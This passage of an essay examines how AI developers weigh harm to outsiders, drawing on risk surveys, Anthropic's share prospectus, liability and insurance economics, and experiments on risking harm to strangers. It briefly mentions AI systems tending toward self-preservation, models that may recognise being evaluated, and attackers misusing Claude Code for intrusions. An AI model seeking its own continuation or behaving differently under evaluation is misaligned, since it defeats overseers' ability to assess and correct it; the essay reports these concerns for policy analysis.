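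Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The link between concern and familiarity might mean that sceptics would worry more if they read more, or that people who find the idea implausible don't bother to study it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are a rough guide. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some of those who think the danger is exaggerated still take it seriously.

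An executive who shares the sceptics' view expects little harm, so we can't infer from the release of GPT-5 how he weighs other people's lives. Executives who have publicly put the risk at 10% or more can't say they expect little harm from AI as a whole, though they can still say it of a particular model.

### Surveys of the public

Australians have answered some unusually direct questions about how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a 2025 survey of 933 people that he helped to run. In his paraphrase of the questions:

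- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Half of these Australians turned down a 1% risk even with a solution to climate change included, which is a problem for nearly everyone who has proposed a limit. Bostrom's model puts the break-even risk for 20 extra years of life at 33%, and even more respondents would presumably have refused Aaronson's 2%. Those who refused may not believe in the benefits, or they may care about more than their own life expectancy. But up to half were willing to consider a risk vastly greater than the 1 in 100 million a year that Russell thinks people would accept.

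The answers also depend somewhat on how the questions are worded. People who want AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of a faulty product rather than extinction. The question about delay, as Noetel describes it, includes what people would gain by waiting but not what they would lose. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a 10-year delay. If the catastrophe killed everyone, cutting its risk from 5% to 0.5% would prevent 360 million expected deaths. A respondent who agreed with Bostrom that AI could soon prevent most deaths might therefore oppose the delay. Few respondents probably considered this, and nobody knows whether AI could prevent those deaths.

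Most other polls measure how dangerous people think AI is, not how much danger they would accept. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australian adults by text message whether they believed AI poses a risk of human extinction within 20 years, and only 25% said yes. So many of the people who gave strict answers in Noetel's survey may have been judging a risk they considered hypothetical. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

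Americans seem concerned too. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The poll used the exact wording of a statement that Altman and Amodei had signed two months earlier, so people can evidently agree with it and still build more capable AI. To come closer to asking for consent, pollsters would need to describe a particular release, give the range of expert estimates of the risk and the expected benefits, and ask people in many countries whether the release should go ahead.

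## Anthropic's share prospectus: what harm to others costs the developer

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus had to describe the risks of Anthropic's models to potential investors, though the company had never asked the public to accept those risks. Much of the risk section explains how harm to other people could cost Anthropic money. A developer that cared only about profit would ignore any harm that didn't cost it money.

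### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed about 38 pages of risks for its share sale, though AI is only one of its businesses. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with enough safeguards and oversight.

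Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

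The company also has a strong reason to keep releasing models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Delaying a release for safety therefore costs Anthropic revenue, and the people making the judgement calls know this.

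In the same draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear, but also said it believed the market would reward safe and trustworthy AI. Even a selfish company would do safety work that pays for itself, so only spending beyond that is evidence of concern for other people, and outsiders can't tell where profitable spending ends. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

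### Why harm to others appears as harm to the business

Anthropic writes that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It lists the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which could "adversely affect our business". Someone who might be hurt in such an incident could find this cold.

Securities law requires a company to disclose risks to its shareholders' investment, so harm to anyone else belongs in the prospectus only if it might reduce the value of the shares. A drug company similarly has to explain that patient deaths could lead to lawsuits and lower sales. A developer would write much the same warnings whether it gave outsiders equal weight or none, so the form of the warnings doesn't prove indifference.

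The number of warnings isn't good evidence of concern either. Investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk and the shares then fall, so lawyers prefer to include too much. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. The warnings in these press accounts also give no probabilities, so Anthropic may consider some of the risks remote.

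The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. That may be how lawyers write, but Anthropic's founders could have been blunter in the letter they included in the same document.

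After publishing the prospectus, Anthropic can't plausibly claim that it never foresaw attackers misusing its models or a model breaking into someone else's systems. The prospectus also shows how harm to outsiders can hurt the company, mainly through lawsuits, new regulation, damage to its reputation and lost customers. If an attacker uses Claude to break into a hospital and nobody discovers that Claude was involved, Anthropic faces none of these consequences.

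Anthropic can also suffer for harm it did not cause. It warns that a serious incident involving any developer's model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This gives each developer a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful. But rivals would also bear part of the damage from Anthropic's own accidents, and a selfish company would ignore that part too.

### What the developer maximises

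Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build an economic model of a release decision in which the developer's incentives differ from the public's. The model has N households and one developer, which has already designed its system. Using the system can harm the user, and each additional user also causes some harm to every household, for example by spreading false information. Households consider the harm from their own use when deciding whether to buy, but they can't avoid the harm from other people's use.

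The developer charges each user the full amount the system is worth to that user, so it gains u − i per user, where u is the value of using the system and i is the expected harm to the user. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer suffers the wider harm just as one household would. If h is the harm one more user is expected to cause to each household, the developer releases the system when

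u − i ≥ h

A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's welfare equally, would have to count that harm once for each household. The planner would release only when

u − i ≥ N × h

In a country of 100 million households, the developer counts one hundred-millionth of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the public, so the developer's estimate of h is lower than the public's to begin with.

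This can lead the developer to skip a test that is well worth doing. Suppose there are 1,000 households, including the developer's own, and the developer gains $10 per user. There is a 90% chance that the system harms nobody else and a 10% chance that each user costs every household 50 cents. A test on a few people would show which is true, and for simplicity the test is free.

| Expected gain per user | Release without testing | Test, then release only if harmless |
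| --- | --- | --- |
| To the developer | $9.95 | $9.00 |
| To everyone together | −$40.00 | $9.00 |

In the bad case, each user does $500 of damage in total, but the developer bears only 50 cents of it and would still want to release. The test is worthless to the developer because no result could change its decision. But the test turns an expected loss of $40 per user into a gain of $9 for all households together, including the developer's. The developer collects that whole gain, while the other households go from an expected loss of about $50 per user to no loss.

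In the full model, the developer has some reason to test, because a test can give a result bad enough to stop even the developer from releasing the system. If it expects an immediate release to leave it worse off, it always tries the system on at least a few people first. It may even test on too many people, because a test on real people can harm others and the developer undercounts that harm too. OpenAI's hacking tests in the summer of 2026 are a reminder that testing can harm others.

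Guerreiro and colleagues assume a selfish developer, with a weight w of 0 on harm to others, and work out what it would do. In their model, the developer's own share of the harm does little to restrain it, so restraint depends largely on courts and regulators. None of this is evidence about Anthropic's motives.

### When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), revised in September 2024, shows that making the developer pay for the harm afterwards is an effective remedy if the developer and the public agree about the risks and the developer can pay in full. Developers often can't pay in full because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. A developer has no financial reason to avoid damage beyond what it can pay.

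Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to others, which is an expected harm of $5 billion. The firm can lose at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay only 1% of that, or $10 million, which is 0.2% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would save others $2.5 billion on average but save the firm only $5 million, so a selfish firm would refuse to pay $6 million for it.

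Anthropic is far larger than this. Before the listing, people expected it to be worth about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and at the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The table shows what share of the damage firms with different levels of resources could pay for.

| What the firm could pay | Damage of $500 billion | Damage of $15 trillion |
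| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| $132 billion | 26% | 0.9% |
| $1.5 trillion | 100% | 10% |

A firm worth $1.5 trillion has far more to lose than a small start-up, so the threat of liability should restrain it much more. But the victims of a disaster probably couldn't collect nearly that much. Most of Anthropic's value is profit that investors expect in future, and a disaster that made Claude unsellable would destroy much of it. Anthropic's suppliers would also compete with the victims for whatever was left. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* puts the company's commitments for computing capacity at more than $600 billion.

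Removing the cap would not be enough if the developer underestimated the risk. A developer that believes the risk is 0.1% when it is 1% expects to pay $500 million instead of $5 billion, even if it would have to pay for all the damage. In their 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging for actual damage doesn't align incentives when beliefs differ in this way.

A regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, which avoids the problem of bankruptcy. But to set the right tax, it would have to know what the developer believes, since a developer that already fears the harm needs a smaller tax. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their fear.

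### Approval in two stages

In 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed that a regulator, not the developer, decide whether to release a system. The regulator either approves the system or requires a test and sets the number of participants. After the test, it permits a full release or has the system withdrawn. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society because the regulator counts all the harm and uses the public's estimate of the risk. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already run "sandboxes" in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and some road-safety authorities have done something similar with driverless cars.

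Guerreiro and colleagues were less optimistic about approval in the earlier version, where the developer also chooses how novel a system to build, and more novel systems are more uncertain. A regulator that sees only the finished system can stop a bad release but can't make the developer choose the right project. The earlier version is probably more realistic for frontier AI, where the research itself can endanger outsiders.

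Both versions assume that the regulator can undo a release and that the test is informative. These assumptions may not hold for the most capable models. The regulator cannot undo a release once people have downloaded the weights. In its September draft, Anthropic said that models may be aware of being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A trial with a limited number of users would also probably miss a one-in-a-million catastrophe, even if everyone was honest.

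### What an outsider can claim in court

A developer expects to pay even less if victims might lose in court. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and a few attempts succeeded. Suppose one of those organisations sued Anthropic in an American court.

Under negligence law, it would have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. Each step is open to dispute:

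- **Duty:** Anthropic had no contract with the victim, and the hackers chose to commit the crime. Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime if it was foreseeable, and Anthropic's own prospectus would make this misuse hard to call unforeseeable.
- **Reasonable care:** Nobody has settled what this means for a frontier model. A company's safety framework may help a court decide, which is another reason for companies to keep their promises vague.
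- **Cause:** The victim normally has to show that the damage would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic could reply that the hackers would have used another model. This is the argument from marginal risk again, and in court it can defeat the whole claim.
- **Type of loss:** Many courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, without any injury or damage to property. Much of the harm from a hacked network is financial.

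Outsiders have one advantage over customers because they never agreed to terms of service that limit what they can claim. Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from AI can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Its most common form covers defective products, and in the United States it can protect bystanders as well as buyers. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, but the person harmed in that case was a user, not a bystander.

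The European Union has settled that point by including software, and therefore AI, in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some technically difficult cases. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty software, so a hospital that lost money in a cyberattack could not use it.

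A broader form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should apply it to the development of some advanced AI. He also proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, to charge developers for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage and reveals that the developer had taken a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion. The developer would then owe $10 million for the damage and $500 million for the risk, and it would pay before a larger disaster could bankrupt it.

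This addresses the problem of limited liability directly, but a court would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and the ratio in this example is 50 to 1.

A different objection is that full liability could stop good releases. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will sometimes withhold a system that would have left the public better off. This objection is more persuasive for a medical model than for an image editor that makes fake nude images of strangers.

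### What insurers will cover

Insurance could fill part of the gap. It gives victims a source of money beyond the developer's own, and if insurers charge careless firms more, those firms have a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic tells investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident may be impossible for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to insure. It also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic presents this as a danger to shareholders, who could face large uninsured losses, but victims could also go uncompensated.

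OpenAI has had the same difficulty getting insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims. The $300 million would cover 0.06% of $500 billion in damage.

Insurers are becoming more cautious about businesses that use AI, too. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filed exclusion is only a clause an insurer may use, and few policies seem to contain one so far. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but some of those cover only a model the customer declared in advance, or exclude systems the customer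 can't explain. Someone harmed by a small company's AI agent might win in court and then find that the company has neither insurance nor money to pay the damages.

National Law Review points out that insurance against cyberattacks went through a similar stage before a specialised market developed. It is reasonable to hope for the same with ordinary accidents, but less so with catastrophes, because insurers rely on many separate losses that don't all happen at once.

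### Who controls Anthropic

Courts and insurers therefore leave much of the possible harm out of the company's accounts. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it isn't an ordinary profit-seeking firm, and its legal structure partly supports that claim.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That last group includes outsiders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

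If Anthropic's leaders want to withhold a profitable model, ordinary shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote the leaders out. The seven founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors.

This lets the founders protect outsiders but does not oblige them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests, so the people "materially affected" cannot enforce that duty. thezvi adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a transition begins that ends with their special share being cancelled,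 which would give the trust more influence.

The founders also have money at stake. Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the end of November. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would still leave him with about $5 billion. The pledge weakens the founders' personal motive to take risks for profit, though they may also want the company to succeed so they can give more away.

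Anthropic would face commercial pressure even if a founder controlled all the shareholder votes. It has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it, and it warns that slower growth could make it hard to meet its obligations. According to thezvi, it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research.

### The November training delay

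On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, will start in January instead of November. Amodei said the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report on WPXI's website. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety by January was unsatisfactory. He announced the delay in the same essay in which he proposed new laws.

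This slowdown is better evidence of concern for outsiders than the company's legal structure, because it required a sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused training after incidents that were already causing it trouble, whereas Anthropic acted without such an incident. Anthropic slowed down, at least slightly, five weeks after thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that it would not do so on its own.

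The delay is modest, however, relative to the company's pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a year with all progress stopped for six weeks would still bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual delay will set Anthropic back less than a full stop would, since it affects only one model's pretraining and the company can keep improving and selling its existing models.

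Anthropic may also gain from the delay. Better security protects the model from theft, and better alignment makes it a better product. The announcement supported Amodei's case for laws that would also slow his competitors. Outsiders can't easily check whether the training run would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. A single day's price change isn't enough to show that investors reward caution and that developers could therefore protect outsiders at no cost to themselves.

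Economists measure how investors react to an announcement by comparing the change in the share price that day with the change they would have expected, given movements in the wider market and in similar companies' shares. They estimate the expected change from a long trading history, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven days. Newly listed shares also often move sharply for reasons unrelated to the company's decisions. Investors were reacting to a whole essay, which called for an industry-wide slowdown and more regulation. Some may have expected new laws to hold back Anthropic's competitors, or taken the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead.

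The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. If Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion before the rise, it gained roughly $240 billion, more than three times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. A six-week delay to one model is very unlikely to be worth that much.

Even a perfect measurement would show only what the delay was worth to shareholders. They gain if the delay prevents a lawsuit or a scandal, but there is no reason for the share price to reflect damage that the company would never have to pay for.

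## Experiments on choosing risks for other people

Outsiders can only guess how much gain and how much harm the people who approve a release expect from it. In a laboratory, the experimenter can fix both in advance. If people then choose differently when a harm falls on a stranger instead of on themselves, the reason can't be that they estimated the harm differently.

### Gambling on someone else's behalf

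Many experiments have tested whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. Participants choose between a safe option and a gamble, either for themselves or for another person, who has no say in the choice but receives the outcome. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 of these studies, with 7,576 participants. On average, people took almost exactly as much risk for others as for themselves. The difference was 0.009 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about 0.11 in either direction.

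The results differ between kinds of decision, which the average doesn't show. In the table, a positive number means people took more risk for others than for themselves. The last column compares a random person choosing for someone else with a random person choosing for themselves, assuming choices follow a bell curve.

| Kind of decision | Difference, in standard deviations | Chance that the person choosing for someone else takes more risk |
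| --- | --- | --- |
| Money, all studies | 0.01 | 50% |
| Money, when the choice is between losses | −0.26 | 43% |
| Medical treatment | −0.27 | 43% |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 65% |

The relationship studies concern choices such as whether to start dating someone. They found the largest difference in the table, but it has the narrowest support because they all used or adapted the same set of imaginary scenarios.

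One explanation for the pattern is that people choose for others whatever society approves of. Society approves of some risk-taking in relationships, but blames a doctor who gambles with a patient's life. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) applied this theory to physical safety, where it predicts more caution for others. If the theory is right, staff in a company culture that admires speed would take more risk on other people's behalf than staff in one that admires caution, even if both cared equally about the people affected.

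Two other meta-analyses give a similar overall picture. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves, by about 0.10 standard deviations. The second, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were 0.33 standard deviations more cautious for others when losses were possible, and about equally cautious when only gains were possible. A release that might injure people is closer to the medical studies and the studies of losses, so this evidence points weakly towards more caution for others.

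Professionals who regularly decide for others might behave differently from students. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Participants read about a pension investment, layoffs or a salary negotiation and rated how strongly they preferred the risky plan, from 1 to 9. The financial advisers averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for a client. In the other three experiments, the two averages differed by no more than 0.05. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiments were too small to reliably detect a difference as slight as Polman and Wu's average, but they would probably have detected a large one.

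None of these studies measures w, the weight a decision-maker gives to other people's harm, because the decision-maker usually gains nothing at the other person's expense. G and C are then zero, so the decision rule G − C + w(B − H) > 0 reduces to w(B − H) > 0. Anyone who gives the other person any weight will choose whatever seems best for that person, whether w is 1 or 0.01.

Caution on someone else's behalf isn't always kind. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019) report two preregistered experiments in which people were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the gamble paid better on average than the safe option. They attribute this to participants whose other choices showed antisocial motives, which suggests that some of the apparent caution was a way of giving the other person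 less.

*Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that when people chose for a stranger and the outcome was real, cautious participants took more risk than they did for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less. This is mildly reassuring about executives who like taking risks, because an executive who did the same would not simply apply his own appetite for risk to everyone else.

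### Profiting from a stranger's pain

To measure w, an experiment has to let people profit from a harm. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, did this with painful electric shocks. Each "decider" repeatedly chose between two options, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always received the money, but in half of the choices the shocks went to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end so that the decisions had real consequences. They kept the decisions secret so that deciders would not have to fear blame or revenge.

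The two kinds of choice differed only in who felt the pain, so comparing them isolates how much weight deciders gave a stranger's pain relative to their own. According to PsyPost, deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger, which corresponds to a w of about 2. They did not discount harm to a stranger, even though they could have profited from it in secret.

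Other researchers have repeated the finding in an online experiment with imaginary shocks. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger, compared with 37% when the shocks were for themselves.

However, the extra weight on a stranger's pain depends on how the choice is set up. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people 240 choices each. In half of the choices, accepting more shocks earned participants more money, and in the other half it reduced their losses. When participants stood to gain money, they gave a stranger's pain more weight than their own, as in the original study. When they stood to lose money, the difference disappeared because they were no longer more sensitive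 to the stranger's pain, not because they had become more sensitive to money.

AI companies can describe the same delay as giving up new revenue or as losing their position to a rival. Anthropic used the language of loss when it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its research. If executives respond as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, thinking in terms of loss would remove their extra concern for strangers but would not push w below 1.

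In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) also varied who received the money. Participants gave up money to spare a stranger pain, but were strongly reluctant to suffer pain themselves so that a stranger could earn money. People may therefore give more weight to harm they would cause than to benefits they could provide. A developer with this tendency would be more cautious about releases than one that weighed both equally.

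People seem to aim for equality when they divide a fixed amount of pain between themselves and someone else. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015), participants who could change the split tried, on average, to even it out. Their choices fit a w closer to 1 than the figure in Crockett and colleagues' study. That higher figure may partly reflect a dislike of earning money from someone else's suffering, as well as concern about the suffering itself.

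Lewandowsky's *Cruel to be kind but not cruel for cash* summarises an experiment by Perera, Canic and Ludvig in which participants were willing to harm a person more to benefit others than to profit themselves. This is consistent with giving everyone equal weight, because a benefit to others can justify some harm. But it also means that developers who believe their product will help humanity may accept harm to outsiders that they would refuse to cause for money.

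### Choosing not to know

People show less concern for others when they can avoid finding out what their choice will do. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) demonstrated this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with two versions of a simple game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying both players.

| Choice | Version 1: chooser / other player | Version 2: chooser / other player |
| --- | --- | --- |
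| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the basic experiment, everyone knew they were playing version 1, and 74% gave up a dollar to choose the fair split, B. Another condition differed only in that choosers could take the $6 without knowing whether it hurt the other player. They knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which one applied. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it.

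Once people have decided not to look, choosing A is reasonable, because it gives the chooser a dollar more than B and gives the other player the same $3 on average. Even someone with a w of 1 would choose A, so the final choice doesn't show neglect of the other player. Any neglect happened earlier, when the chooser didn't press the button.

The results are also hard to explain with any fixed w. In version 1, B costs the chooser $1 and gives the other player $4 more, so anyone with a w above 0.25 should prefer it. They should also want to look, because the information could change their decision. Only people with a w below 0.25 have no reason to look, and the basic experiment suggests they are about 26% of participants. If so, at least 18% of participants would have chosen fairly if they had known the facts, but preferred not to know. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly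 mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or themselves.

The groups were small, with 19 people in the basic condition and 32 in the other, but later research found the same effect. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a comment, also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a double-blind design that controlled for other explanations. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering more than 6,500 participants, found that about 40% chose ignorance when they could and that having this option reduced altruistic choices by about 16 percentage points.

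X may have left Grok out of its risk reports because it preferred not to know the risks, but it may also have been careless or in a hurry. The experiment rules out carelessness and haste because participants could look with one click. A serious study of how a model might hurt outsiders takes money and time, so a developer can skip it for reasons unrelated to avoiding guilt.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. If everyone at an AI company thinks a danger is exaggerated, each person may therefore find it easier to ignore.

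### Markets and groups

Most experiments involve one person making one choice, whereas developers compete in a market. In a 2013 study by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, German participants could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. When people decided alone, 46% let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a market, a buyer and a seller could split €20 if they agreed on a price, and the mouse then died. In this case 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less, and 76% did when there were several buyers and sellers. Because the harm to the mouse was the same in each case, Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

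But market participants also had several rounds in which to trade, while people in the individual condition decided only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the original difference, then let people make individual choices repeatedly. They found that repetition, not the market, accounted for the decline. A separate project published in 2023 tested the effect of competition on moral behaviour with 45 experimental designs and about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

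The market effect is therefore probably much smaller than it first appeared. Repetition may matter more for AI, because the leading developers decide on a new release every few months. Someone who hesitated to approve the first release may find it easier to approve the tenth, even if the risk is no smaller.

Responsibility also weakens when people share it. Dana and colleagues tested this by having two people choose for a third player, who got the selfish outcome only if both chose it. About 65% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% of people deciding alone. At that rate, both members of a pair would choose it 42% of the time, so two people who could each block the selfish outcome protected the third player less well than one person deciding alone.

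The numbers are again small, but relevant to companies that ask several managers to approve a decision. OpenAI's guidelines for large training runs list three approvers. If each of three people had a 65% chance of choosing the selfish option, all three would choose it 27% of the time, about as often as one person acting alone. So extra approvers help only if the presence of the others doesn't make each one less careful.

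Rival developers share responsibility in a different way, because one of them can cause the harm even if all the others refrain. Falk, Szech and Marcus Neuber tested this by offering money to people in groups of eight in exchange for letting mice die. If even one member accepted, all eight mice died. More people accepted than when each decided about a single mouse.

This result doesn't by itself show that people gave the mice less weight, because anyone who cared only about the effect of their own choice had much less reason to refuse in a group. If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them refused would be about 1.3%. One person's refusal would then save 8 × 1.3%, or about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone.

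### The excuse that someone else would do it

Bartling and Özdemir ran a more direct test of the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. They compared choices in which another participant could take a selfish action instead with choices in which nobody else could. People were more likely to act selfishly when somebody else could do so in their place, but this made little difference if a social norm clearly condemned the action.

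If this applies to AI companies, the excuse should be weakest for harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as sexual images of children, and strongest for new harms that people don't yet have a firm view on, such as a small increase in the risk of catastrophe. Safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless could make the excuse more respectable for these new harms.

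But a developer may be right that a rival would release something similar. The experiments show that people use this justification more readily in some circumstances than in others, but can't show whether a particular executive would still believe the claim about rivals if it were inconvenient.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

Most participants were students or other members of the public, and none of these experiments set out to study AI developers, so the results don't measure how much weight developers give to outsiders. The experiments are more useful for identifying conditions that could change that weight, but several differences between the laboratory and an AI company could limit even this use.

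**Stakes.** Batteux and colleagues note that studies with real payments usually involved single-digit sums, and deciders in Crockett and colleagues' study could earn at most £20 per choice. The founders of AI companies can have billions at stake. More people will accept a harm when offered more money, but w does not necessarily fall. It compares what people would pay to spare a stranger with what they would pay to spare themselves, and both amounts might rise with wealth.

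Hypothetical choices are an even less reliable guide to how people will act. In *What we say and what we do*, participants chose between earning money and preventing shocks to another person. They were much more willing to let the other person suffer when the money and shocks were real than when both were hypothetical. An executive's sincere statement that he would never trade safety for profit is therefore weak evidence of what he will do.

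Mayiwar's results suggest that professional experience alone doesn't make people more or less careful with other people's risks. Accountability may matter more. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference disappeared when they were accountable for the decision. They also cite evidence that doctors are more cautious with patients partly because they fear legal consequences. Outsiders harmed by AI often can't trace the harm or win in court, so developers face less of this pressure than doctors do.

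People who choose to work at an AI company, and those who rise to run it, may differ from the average participant. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who were more willing to accept harm as a means to a better outcome gave less extra weight to a stranger's pain. That attitude might be common among people who believe that AI will bring enormous benefits and that somebody has to take risks to get them. But some people join these companies because they worry about the danger. Crockett and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits minded both their own pain and the stranger's less, so these traits don't necessarily mean a lower w.

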